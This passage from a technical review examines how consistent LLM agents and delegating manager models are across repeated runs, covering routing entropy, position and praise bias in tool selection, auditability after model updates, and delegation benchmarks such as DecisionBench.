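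This limits what repetition can fix. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by two points at most, because an agent that takes a wrong first step often ends up at the same wrong answer. Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, Llama, Claude and GPT-5 got 87% to 88% of their answers right but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini, the rule raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. The shop could ask its manager three times where a complaint should go, before any worker starts, and pass the complaint to a person if the answers differ. This check would miss a manager that picks the same wrong worker every time.

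### Training an agent to repeat itself

Counting distinct sequences treats every difference alike, whether an agent rephrases a search or refuses a refund that it granted in another run. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure that takes account of meaning. They start two independent runs from the same point and compare the actions at each step. A language model that judges whether one statement follows from another gives a distance of 0 if the two actions amount to the same thing, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 in all other cases. The divergence is the expected value of

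d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …

where dₜ is the distance at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later differences count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, two runs that agree at the start, partly differ at the next step and contradict each other at the one after have a sum of 0 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26 so far.

Abichandani and colleagues prove that if the divergence U is below 1/4, one group of equivalent actions contains the agent's next action with probability at least 1 − 2U. A divergence of 0.1 thus means that the agent does essentially the same thing next at least 80% of the time. The proof assumes that the judging model sorts actions into consistent groups, and the model's errors can break that assumption.

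The researchers then trained small Qwen models with a reward for low predicted divergence. They tested the models on two benchmarks in which agents use tools while talking to a user, running each task eight times at temperature zero. They measured how much the agents' progress varied between runs using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a model with 3 billion parameters, training cut this coefficient by 50.5% on ToolSandbox and by 30.9% on τ²-bench, which includes airline customer service.

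For a 7-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) rose by 14.2%. On one task, for example, the agent's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354. The runs had become more alike, largely because more of them failed, but dividing by the smaller average raised the coefficient from about 1.4 to 2.8. For the same model, training reduced the divergence itself from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but left it at about 0.87 on τ²-bench. So the method did not make the larger agent's actions more consistent on the customer-service benchmark, which is closer to the shop's work.

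### Fixed chains of agents

In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) studied systems with several agents. He wrote 32 cases, eight each on lending, trading, money laundering and portfolio rebalancing. In the simplest design, one agent reads the case and gives a verdict, such as approve, refer or deny. In the larger designs, three agents read the case and write reports, other agents read only the reports passed to them, and a final agent gives the verdict. Han decided in advance which agents report to which.

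His main measure is verdict reproducibility, which is the share of a case's runs that gave the most common verdict, averaged over all cases. He ran Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on his own machine five times per case and got the following results.

| Temperature | Seed | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Varied | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Not set | Varied | 0.912 | 0.794 |
| Not set | Not set | 0.831 | 0.744 |

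These figures are higher than an agreement rate would be. If four runs in five give the same verdict, that case scores 0.8, but two new runs with those odds would agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Han also calculated agreement between pairs of runs. With no temperature set and varied seeds, it was 83% for one agent and 66% for ten agents.

Larger commercial models were much steadier. At temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its usual verdict in 1 run out of 320. Claude Opus 5, with its default settings, did so in 1 run out of 960, when it referred a credit application that it otherwise approved. Han treats these results as proof that a repeated run can give a different verdict, not as estimates of how often this happens. He had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which a manager would probably use and which gives runs more chances to diverge. Even so, the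 figures for the 3-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to how much a current manager would vary.

A system's verdicts can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on its design. At temperature zero, the one-agent and ten-agent systems each gave the same verdicts on every run, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. The model and the cases were the same, so the difference came from the arrangement of the agents and the roles Han gave them. He calls this arrangement a hidden policy. A manager that answers one complaint itself but calls several workers for an identical one is in effect switching between such designs, even though nobody has changed its settings.

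### The same verdict from a different process

Han also compared the reports that led to the verdicts. He ran the ten-agent system ten times per case without setting the temperature. The traces differed between runs in all 32 cases, but the verdicts differed in only 25. In the other seven, the agents wrote different reports every time and still reached the same decision. An auditor who saw the same verdict ten times therefore could not assume that the system had reached it in the same way each time.

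Exact comparison counts even a moved comma as a difference, so Han tried a looser test. A case passes if, at every stage, the outputs from all the runs contain the same numbers and the same possible actions. Of the 32 cases, 8 passed with one agent and none passed with five or more. When he compared only the recommended actions, 18 cases passed with one agent and 1 with five. Han points out that part of this decline occurs because a longer chain has more stages that must all match.

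### Stability from treating every case alike

As Han added agents to the small model's chain, verdict reproducibility fell from 0.912 with one agent to 0.750 with five, then rose to 0.875 with forty. Verdicts are easier to reproduce when a system gives every case the same one, and the forty-agent system escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that the smaller systems had cleared. Han measures how much verdicts vary between cases on a scale from 0, where all cases of the same kind get the same verdict, to 1, where the system uses every possible verdict equally often. This figure fell from 0.324 with one agent to 0.086 with forty.

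He repeated the experiment on 32 real credit applications. A conventional statistical model, used for comparison, denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. With fifty agents, the small model denied 30 of the 32, and a larger one, with 8 billion parameters, referred 30. A single agent at temperature zero produced exactly the same text in every run, a perfect score for consistency, but it approved all 32 applications.

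That last result also weakens Han's suggestion that long chains cause the uniformity, because the small model treated every application alike when it worked alone. Two agents distinguished between applications better than either one or fifty. Adding agents also changed how much text each one read and how many reports came in at each stage, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length. It does show that a reproducibility score should be paired with a measure of whether different cases get different treatment. For a manager model, that would mean checking that complaints about fraud and bookkeeping errors go to different workers, and that each complaint goes to the same worker when the run is repeated.

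### When the old system is gone

All these comparisons use runs from about the same time. Audits usually happen months later, when the model may have changed. Han ran his 32 cases on four releases of Claude Opus that appeared over 185 days. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first in every case. The third and fourth each matched the first in 29 of the 32 cases (0.906). Every changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The cases that changed in the third release differed from those that changed in the fourth, so an auditor can't tell from the total of 29 which past decisions need checking.

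The provider also withdrew the temperature setting, which Han needed for exact repeats. When he asked Claude Opus 5 to run at temperature zero, the service rejected the request and reported that the setting was deprecated. For Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter ignores the setting without showing an error.

A new version of a system can decide the same case differently, even when the system isn't a language model. Han fitted a simple statistical credit model, then refitted it with more data. The two versions were almost equally good overall at telling good borrowers from bad, but they disagreed on 23 of 1,937 decisions. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the denial threshold of 0.55, so the old version denied the application and the new one referred it. Each version gave the same decision every time it was run. An auditor would therefore need the old version to reproduce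 the denial.

Han's name for the general problem is the Verifiability Gap. It is the shortfall between the checking that a decision calls for and the checking that the surviving evidence allows:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The requirement grows with an agent's authority. If the shop's fraud worker only summarises a customer's login history, a short note may be enough. If it can freeze her account, the shop may later have to show why the worker did so and how it reached the decision. According to Han, an organisation that falls short can explain the decision better, keep what it needs to reproduce the process, or give the agent less authority, for example by having a person approve each freeze.

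Han also expresses the gap in bits, the unit of routing entropy. Suppose an account has been frozen, and four equally likely routes could have led to the freeze. An auditor needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits to identify the right one. If the shop recorded only whether the billing worker took part, that record provides at most 1 bit, which leaves a gap of at least 1 bit. Han notes that storing enough bits is necessary but not sufficient, since the data must also bear on the route. A copy of the shop's entire catalogue, for example, would add many bits without helping the auditor identify the route.

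The experiments illustrate how such a gap can arise, but Han doesn't measure its size for any actual decision. He tests only reproduction, not how well the agents' explanations reflect what they did.

### Steady averages and unsteady tasks

Benchmark results seem more reassuring. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve images and more than 500 tools. They ran the whole benchmark three times for two of the models. The standard deviation of the average success rate was only 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6.

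An agent's average score can stay nearly the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, independently. The standard deviation of its average score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, yet two runs would give different results on about half of the tasks.

An agent's average scores can be similar across runs even when its results on individual tasks differ. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on the 107 planning problems in *ORAgentBench*, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. When tasks were grouped by difficulty, each group's average score had a standard deviation of at most 6.5 points across runs. But the agent passed 47 tasks at least once and only 14 all three times, so the result depended on the run for 33 tasks, almost a third of the total.

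Bjarnason and colleagues found the same contrast in 60,000 runs of programming agents. Each configuration attempted 500 tasks ten times, and its best and worst average scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. These last two figures matter more than the average to a customer with a single complaint.

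Pass or fail is a coarse description of a run. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, clinical agents did 50 tasks five times each under identical conditions. The steps differed between runs in 28 to all 50 of the tasks, depending on the model and settings. The type of medical order they placed changed less often, in 15% to 40% of the tasks where they placed any. Many of the differences in steps therefore didn't affect the patient's record, but some did.

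Runs that never finish also make it harder to measure consistency. *ARIA* (2026), a system that tests the screens and controls in cars, ran six test scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three gave the same result every time. Most of the variation in the other three came from runs that hit a limit on steps or retries and stopped with an error. Runs that reached a verdict generally agreed. An overseer of the shop would want to know whether two runs differ because the manager sent the complaint to different workers or because one run stopped before finishing.

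Small shifts in an average can also lead developers to credit or blame the wrong agent. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a fixed sequence of agents that identifies rare diseases, reports reruns on 624 patients with one of the later agents removed. These agents start work after the diseases have been ranked, so removing them could not affect the ranking. Accuracy still moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, because the same earlier agent generated a new ranking for each rerun at temperature 0.3. A developer who compared only one pair of runs might have concluded that the agent that writes the explanation was making the diagnoses worse. A shop that compares two managers, or a manager with and without its fraud worker, can make the same mistake. Mehta found that rankings of models based on single runs were wrong 29.3% of the time.

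### From tools and fixed chains to workers

A manager chooses a worker through a tool call, so experiments on tool choice are relevant to delegation, but how they apply depends on the software. In OpenAI's kit each worker is a separate tool, so sending the complaint to billing in one run and to fraud in the next would lower Yagubyan's tool-sequence similarity. In Claude Code the worker's name is only an argument to a single tool, so the same switch would leave the similarity at 1.0.

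The finding that differences in arguments are benign doesn't extend to delegation. The arguments in Yagubyan's study were things like search phrases, dates and the text of emails, and writing a date in another format does no harm. In a delegation, the arguments include the choice of worker and the whole brief, and leaving a fact out of the brief can do harm.

Workers also overlap more than tools do. Only one of Yagubyan's tools could send an email, whereas all three of the shop's workers could reasonably take the complaint. This suggests that managers vary more in their choice of worker than agents do in their choice of tool. But a manager may have only a few workers with clear descriptions, and it may run on a newer and steadier model than the ones Yagubyan tested. The figure for managers could therefore be higher or lower than his 0.87.

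None of the agents in Han's chains chooses which agent works next, and he leaves a comparison with a system that plans its own steps to future work. His results show how much variation remains when the route is fixed. With ten agents in a fixed order and no temperature set, two runs disagreed on about a third of the verdicts. Similarly, a shop that wrote "fraud check, then refund" into its code and used a small model could run the same workers in the same order every time, yet issue a refund on some runs and not on others for the same request.

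## Experiments on how a manager chooses a worker

A researcher could measure how much a manager's own choices vary by giving it the refund complaint fifty times, with the same workers and settings, and counting how often it calls billing, fraud or general support. Searches of research papers published since June 2025 found no study that does this for any task. The closest experiments either repeat tasks on systems without a manager or examine a manager's choices across many different tasks.

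### The nearest repeated-run studies

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, asked 739 questions ten times each on a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation. The system decides which tools and document collections to use, what to search for and how many searches to run at once. Ten runs give 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 in total. A judging model classified the two answers as different in 8,092 pairs (24%). For each of those pairs, the researchers found the first step where the two runs acted differently.

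In 476 (5.9%) of the 8,092 pairs without equivalent answers, the runs first differed in their choice of tools or document collections, the closest thing in this system to choosing a worker. These 476 make up 1.4% of all pairs, so that choice changes at least that often. The true rate could be much higher, because the researchers set aside all pairs with equivalent answers, and some of those runs may have used different tools too.

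More often, in 1,623 pairs, the runs first differed in how many searches they made in the first round. On a question about usage reports, for example, one run began with four searches and another with three. A manager that sends out several workers at once makes a similar decision, so the number of workers may vary between runs more often than the kind of worker.

A manager can also lengthen a route by delegating the same task twice. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, managers delegated the same task again after 6.6% of worker replies in one condition and 8.6% in another. They did so about as often when the reply was correct. These are counts within single runs, so they don't show how one run differs from another. But if a run had five replies, and each independently had this chance of leading to a repeat, 29% to 36% of runs would contain at least one repeated delegation.

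*From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026), a study of trained routers, measures whether the best model for a query changes when researchers collect the results again. An overseer also needs to know whether the manager's choice changes when it is given the same query again.

### Seven workers and 679 tasks

Zhu and colleagues made the most detailed study of how managers spread their choices over workers, using routing entropy to measure the spread. They first tested four kinds of multi-agent system with GPT-4o as the manager and attributed each failure by hand to the manager or a worker. About 68% of failures came from managers' errors in planning or choosing workers.

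For the main experiment, the researchers gave each manager model seven workers and 679 tasks, including data analysis and report writing. They built the tasks backwards from known answers, such as the birth date of the film director Michael Haneke. For that task, one model listed the steps that lead to the answer, such as recognising a film from its poster and finding out who directed it. Another model wrote the evidence that the workers would find along the way. The first model also added a step, putting the film in a playlist, to test a worker that operates apps. Each step has an answer that software can check, so the researchers could track a manager's success step by step.

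At the first step, the managers sent 67.7% of tasks to one worker and 30.0% to another. The entropy of these choices was about 1 bit, compared with a maximum of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, for seven workers. By the sixth step, the choices were much more even. Three workers received 21.6%, 20.0% and 17.6% of the tasks, and the other four shared the rest.

Zhu and colleagues describe the change in entropy over successive steps t with the equation

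H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term is a decaying oscillation with initial amplitude A, decay rate γ, frequency ω and phase φ. They interpret it as the manager trying out different workers and then settling on a solution. The second term rises as workers' replies accumulate in the manager's context, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate set by β. H₀ is a constant representing the model's own randomness, regardless of the task.

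Both shapes come from analogies with physics. Zhu and colleagues compare the manager to a weight on a spring, because earlier text gives its choices a kind of momentum. They compare the growing context to diffusion, in which particles spread out over time.

The diffusion analogy implies a β of 1/2, or about 0.72 when the entropy is in bits, but the fitted values for six manager models range from 0.87 to 1.37. A faster or slower diffusion would change only the constant, so it can't explain the difference. The equation must also fail in a long enough run, because the logarithm grows without limit while the entropy of seven workers can't exceed 2.81 bits.

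### Differences between tasks or between repeats?

The figures for the first and sixth steps pool the choices of all tested models across all tasks. Zhu and colleagues also fit a separate curve for each of six models, but they don't explain how they calculated each model's entropy, and they report no repeated runs of the same task.

The first-step figures could come from a manager that always sends a given task to the same worker, or from one that ignores the task and picks a worker at random with the same odds. Two runs of the same task would always go to the same worker under the first manager, but only 55% of the time under the second.

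The entropy in a pooled log has two parts:

H(worker) = H(worker | task) + I(worker; task)

Uncertainty about which worker a manager will choose has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains once the task is known, which an overseer wants to measure. The second, called mutual information, is the variation explained by differences between tasks. Pooling several models also adds variation from differences between the models.

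The rise over successive steps is ambiguous in the same way. Many tasks may start with reading whatever the user supplied and then need different specialists. Some also finish early, so the sixth step includes only the longer ones. Entropy would then rise even if every manager followed the same route each time it repeated a task. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to run each task several times, calculate the entropy for each task and average the results.

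### Six adjustable numbers for six steps

The fitted curves follow the data closely, and Zhu and colleagues report p-values below 0.005 for all of them. But the equation has six adjustable numbers and the main analysis covers six steps. Such a curve can pass close to almost any six averages, so a good fit to them would be weak evidence for the theory. A standard significance test also needs more data points than adjustable numbers. The researchers must therefore have used more than six averages or fixed some of the numbers in advance, but they don't say which. Their results tables leave out φ and H₀.

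A second analysis covers twelve steps and is a harder test of the equation. However, Zhu and colleagues fitted the equation again instead of using the six-step values to predict the later steps, and the new wave was much smaller and faded much more slowly. They also found that managers succeeded less often at steps with higher entropy (a correlation of −0.73). This correlation is hard to interpret, because later steps may be both more varied and more difficult. Any two quantities that change steadily over a run will be correlated, even if neither affects the other.

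A is the size of the wave at t = 0, before it has faded. Zhu and colleagues describe the two largest fitted values, 8.42 for GPT-4.1 and 7.65 for Qwen3-Max, as the highest initial entropy, but a choice among seven workers can have at most 2.81 bits of entropy, and all six fitted values are above that. The first choice comes at t = 1, when the wave can add or subtract at most A e^(−γ). The table gives that limit for each model, along with the rise that the logarithm contributes by the sixth step.

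| Manager model | A (bits) | Largest possible effect of the wave at step 1 (bits) | Rise from the logarithm by step 6 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.87 | 1.12 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.10 | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.71 | 0.44 | 2.67 |
| Grok 4 | 4.47 | 2.03 | 2.14 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.65 | 1.12 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.42 | 1.84 | 1.83 |

The large values of A are therefore possible only as settings of a curve, not as amounts of uncertainty. They are also a poor basis for ranking managers. Zhu and colleagues class DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max as aggressive explorers, partly because of their high A, and Gemini and Claude as smooth and conservative. But at the first step, the wave can swing the most in Gemini's curve and the least in DeepSeek's.

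### Clean reports and injected errors

A comparison between conditions is more informative than the exact shape of the curve. Zhu and colleagues replaced the workers' replies with correct, clean evidence and fitted the equation again. The fitted value of A fell from 3.16 to 0.49, and β fell from 0.47 to 0.16. The logarithmic term would therefore add about 0.3 bits over six steps instead of 0.9. If the tasks were the same in both conditions, a different mix of tasks can't explain the change. Faulty or untidy replies apparently lead managers to take a wider range of routes, as one would expect if each reply becomes part of the text the manager uses to make its next choice.

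When the researchers inserted errors instead, A rose to 9.85, β fell to 0.32, and γ fell from its baseline of 1.56 to 1.20, though they write that γ rose. On these figures, the errors made the wave larger but did not make entropy climb faster as the context grew.

Zhu and colleagues say the baseline comes from the same environment as the six models in the table, but its β of 0.47 is far below 0.87, the lowest value among those models. The estimates may depend heavily on which runs the researchers combined or how they fitted the curve, so the large drop in A with clean replies is easier to trust than any single value.

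For tasks that mainly call other programs, β was only 0.01. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the short, structured replies those programs return. The shop might therefore get steadier choices from its manager if the billing worker returned an amount, a date and a status instead of three paragraphs, though nobody has tested this on repeated complaints.

### Less reasoning, better management

Models did worse as managers when they reasoned at length. When Zhu and colleagues switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort, it used about 69% fewer tokens, and the share of steps it got right rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. Qwen3-Max also improved, to 41.3%, when they turned its reasoning off. The researchers suggest that a long chain of reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' replies.

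These figures measure success, not how much the choices vary. More reasoning gives two runs more places to diverge, but it could also lead both to the same conclusion, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long contexts better.

*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in trained managers. A manager trained from a reasoning model tended to solve the problem itself and then hand it to a single worker, even when the worker was better at such problems. A manager trained from an instruction-following model often used three workers and scored higher. The reasoning model's habit would make its route easier to predict, so anyone who judged managers by entropy alone might prefer the lower-scoring one.

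### The first tool on the list

OpenAI's kit presents workers as tools, and experiments on tools show more directly what influences a choice. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models by giving them a request and two to five tools that could all handle it. (MCP is a standard way to connect models to outside tools.) The tools differed in only one respect at a time, such as the name or the description, and the researchers varied their order.

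When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials. With three tools for reporting a software problem, four of the models picked the first in 79% to 96% of trials, compared with 33% by chance.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models at temperature zero on pairs of identical tool listings. Both models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, or in roughly 86% of trials against 14%.

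Even the same model can favor different positions. In an exploratory part of Wang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials. In several of Li and colleagues' comparisons of tools for placing orders, the same model picked the first tool every time. The two studies used different tasks and listings, and either difference could explain the reversal. A developer therefore has to test for position bias with the actual list, rather than look up a model's preferred position and correct for it.

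Li and colleagues separate the effect of position from the effect of a tool's features with a standard model of choice:

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the feature under study and 0 if it doesn't, β is the effect of that feature, and γᵢ is the effect of position i. (These β and γ are unrelated to those in the entropy equation.) In an experiment with two email tools that differed in every respect at once, the effect of the first position was between 0.71 and 2.46 for the four models with precise estimates. If the tools were otherwise equal, those models would pick the first one 67% to 92% of the time. For the same models, the names of a tool's input fields had a stronger effect than position.

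Small technical details could decide which tool was chosen. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id", the tool's share of selections fell to between 1% and 10%, probably because the new name suggests an account number instead of an email address. Renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. When both tools included the same explanation of the field, "recipient_id" no longer lowered the share.

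A clear requirement in the request could also override a tool's position in the list. When the user asked to copy in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. By analogy, a customer's request to freeze her account would probably go to the fraud worker wherever that worker appears in the list. The refund complaint contains no such requirement, so list order is more likely to matter.

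Neither study tested lists of workers, and not all of this applies to them. A worker may have its own fields in OpenAI's kit, but it has only a name and a description in Claude Code. Li and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, and a manager that compares its workers before choosing may depend less on the order in which they are listed.

### Praise and structured facts

Wang also found that adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description, including the phrase "world-class", raised the tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for the smaller OpenAI model and 43 for the larger. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised the share about as much as adding a single superlative.

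Praise sometimes led the models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. If a tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model chose it, with or without praise. But when the limit was a number, such as a 5 MB maximum for a 300 MB file, praise raised the smaller model's share of wrong choices from 16% to 51% and the larger model's from zero to 21%. Wang separated these two kinds of limits after seeing the data, and the comparison rests on only a few applications.

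Listing capabilities as separate fields instead of sentences, and leaving out the praise, raised the smaller model's correct choices in these cases from 49% to 88%. The fields helped mostly by countering praise, since the model chose correctly 84% of the time from ordinary sentences without praise. Only removing the praise helped the larger model. A warning in the instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of five models.

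A shop can avoid this problem more easily than a public directory can, because it writes its own descriptions. But if different teams write them, and the fraud team calls its worker "expert" while the billing team lists only what its worker does, the manager may favour the fraud worker for unclear complaints. A field such as "maximum refund: $500" would give the manager a better basis for comparison. The worker's underlying model may matter as well, since managers in *DecisionBench* (2026) chose workers from their own vendor at 1.5 to 3.7 times the chance rate.

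### Repeatable but arbitrary

A manager that strongly prefers the first option can score as perfectly consistent even when its choice has nothing to do with the task. Suppose billing and fraud both suit a complaint, and the manager always picks whichever is listed first. If billing is first, every run goes to billing, so the entropy is zero and the agreement rate is 100%. Swapping the order sends every run to fraud and leaves both scores unchanged.

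Someone could therefore change the route by accident. Suppose the shop's software lists workers alphabetically, and the fraud team renames its worker "account security", which moves it from second place to first, ahead of billing. Refund complaints might then start with a check on the customer's account, even though nobody changed the model, the temperature or the instructions. Adding a new worker or loading the list from another database could have the same effect.

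Wang recommends that public directories shuffle their listings, which is fair to the companies that supply the tools. If a manager favored workers by their position in a list, shuffling the list would expose that hidden bias as variation between runs. For example, if the manager always picked the first worker and the software shuffled the list before every run, two runs would choose the same worker only half the time with two workers, and a third of the time with three.

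Listing the workers in a fixed order keeps the choice repeatable, but the developer should still test other orders before relying on it, because repeating the test in the original order can't show whether the order affects the choice. If the same complaint goes to a different worker when the list is reversed, the developer can rewrite the descriptions or add a rule that settles such cases.

### Repeated choices at different temperatures

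In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) repeated identical choices, though not a manager's choice of worker. Six agents, built on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, formed groups to answer questions, and each agent decided whether to stay in its group or join another. The researchers define consistency as the probability that an agent gives the same preference when they repeat the same comparison. With a prompt that led the agents through five steps, consistency fell steadily as the temperature rose.

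| Temperature | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 |

An agent that chose between two groups by tossing a coin would repeat its answer half the time, so a repeat rate of 0.51 is close to chance. The probability that five independent choices all match would be 47% at temperature zero but only 3% at temperature 1.0. The choices also got worse, as the correlation between the agents' preferences and the true value of the groups fell from 0.71 to 0.55.

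The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the temperature. A plain request for a preference gave a consistency of 0.64 at temperature zero, the same as the five-step prompt gave at temperature 0.7. The five steps were to compare skills, look for gaps, estimate each group's performance, consider coordination overhead and then decide. Developers who can't set their manager's temperature might get a similar benefit by telling it what to compare before it chooses a worker.

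These results are only a rough guide to delegation, because each agent was deciding where it would do best itself and the models date from 2024. Rounding rarely changes a clear choice, so the low values at temperature zero are surprising. The downward trend is therefore more convincing than the values themselves.

### A manager trained on its results

Ke and colleagues trained a small manager model to write a complete plan in one step. The plan names the workers, gives them their inputs and specifies which must wait for others. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. The manager never sees a worker's reply, so unlike with the managers that Zhu and colleagues tested, a faulty or unusual reply can't change the route.

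During training, the manager wrote 32 plans for each question. Each plan received a reward of 1 if it led to the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and training made plans that beat their group's average more likely. If all 32 plans succeed, none beats the average, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. This kind of training therefore doesn't favour either of two workers that are equally good at a task, and any preference the manager develops between them would be partly due to chance.

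The trained manager ran workers side by side on problems made up of independent parts, and mostly in sequence on problems in which each step depends on the last. As the problems got harder, it added workers but kept the same overall arrangement. Ke and colleagues call the manager stable on this evidence, but they compared tasks of different difficulty, so the result doesn't establish that two runs of one task would use the same workers. The manager was also less consistent on problems that reuse earlier answers, varying both the number and the order of workers.

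Ke and colleagues allowed the manager at most one worker on competition mathematics problems. After 20 training steps, the manager delegated every problem, mainly to two workers, one that criticises and revises its own answers and one that stages a debate. Ke and colleagues don't report whether the same problem always went to the same worker.

The researchers averaged the trained manager's accuracy over eight attempts at each test question. If they kept the plans from those attempts, they could count how often the manager named a different worker for the same question.

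## Benchmarks that grade delegation: does the choice of worker change the result?

The manager's choice between the billing and fraud workers doesn't matter to the customer if both would resolve her refund complaint equally well. But a manager that switches between them from run to run will sometimes fail her if only one would resolve it. Several benchmarks from 2026 help distinguish these cases because they grade a manager's delegations as well as its final results.

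### Eleven models that can call one another

*DecisionBench* tested eleven models from seven companies as managers, one at a time, with the other ten available as workers. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: 133 GAIA questions that require research and calculation, 132 τ-bench conversations with airline and shop customers, and 160 BFCL tasks that require the right series of function calls. The manager could do all the work itself or delegate parts of it up to ten times per task, and a worker saw only the brief.

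The researchers tested five conditions that varied what the managers knew about their workers. In one, managers saw only a list of names. In three others, the prompt also described each worker's strengths and weaknesses, and managers could look up a fuller profile. These descriptions were based on published claims in one condition, test results in another, and summaries by two outside models in the third. In the fifth, managers could look up the profiles with test results, but the prompt contained no descriptions. With eleven managers and 425 tasks, this made 23,375 task instances.

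To define the best worker, the researchers tested all eleven models on a separate fifth of the tasks. A program labelled each step in these runs with one of seven skills, such as information retrieval or numerical computation, using simple rules based on details such as the tool's name. This gave each model a pass rate for each skill. When a manager later delegated a piece of work, the program found the most common skill label among the manager's own steps up to that point. The best worker was the model with the highest pass rate for that skill.

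This definition is rough because it depends on what the manager has been doing rather than on what the brief asks for. A manager that searches for five steps and then delegates a calculation is graded on whether it chose a good searcher. In the four conditions with profiles, most of the graded delegations (688 of 832) also got the same label, "tool-call schema adherence", which is the default for any tool call that fits no other category. Some pass rates are based on very few tests. Claude Opus 4.7's rate for following company policy is based on only 11 tests.

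| What the manager had | Graded delegations | Share to the best worker | GAIA score | τ-bench score | BFCL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | 40.7% | 69.5% | 53.6% |
| Published claims in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% | 39.5% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Test results in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% | 40.3% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| Model-written summaries in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% | 39.3% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
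| Test results on request only | 122 | 29.5% | 40.8% | 69.4% | 53.9% |

A manager that picked one of its ten workers at random would reach the best one 10% of the time. Managers given only the workers' names did slightly better than that, and managers that could look up test results did about three times as well. Final scores barely changed. The 95% confidence intervals for the four conditions' effects on overall quality all include zero and lie between −2.5 and +1.7 percentage points.

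The researchers conclude that managers choose better when they look up information than when they find it in the prompt. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In the fairest comparison, between the two conditions that used the same test results, there were so few delegations that the gap between 20.8% and 29.5% could be due to chance. The larger gap, between 14.2% and 29.5%, could also come from an instruction that only managers with profiles received, which told them to delegate when a worker had a materially higher pass rate than they did. Despite their higher share, managers that looked up results reached the best worker 36 times, compared with 48 times for managers with only names, because they delegated much less.

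### How much could better choices gain?

The researchers also estimated how well the managers given only the workers' names would have done with ideal delegation. They assumed that the manager handed each whole task to the worker best at the task's main skill, and that this worker succeeded as often as it had in the earlier tests. On these assumptions, scores would rise by 27 points on GAIA, 15 on τ-bench and 31 on BFCL.

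These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the brief includes everything the worker needs and that delegation itself causes no losses. If workers reached only 70% of their tested pass rates, the gains would shrink to 15, 6 and 19 points. Picking the top scorer from a small test also exaggerates how good it is. If ten workers all had a true pass rate of 70% and each did 11 test tasks, the highest of the ten scores would average about 90%.

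Much of the estimated gain comes from replacing a weak model with a strong one. MiniMax M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA as a manager and would score 80% with ideal delegation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro already scored 93% on the same benchmark. A company could get most of that improvement by changing the manager model, without any delegation. The researchers note that a manager that could pick a different worker for each step might beat their estimate, but they didn't calculate this.

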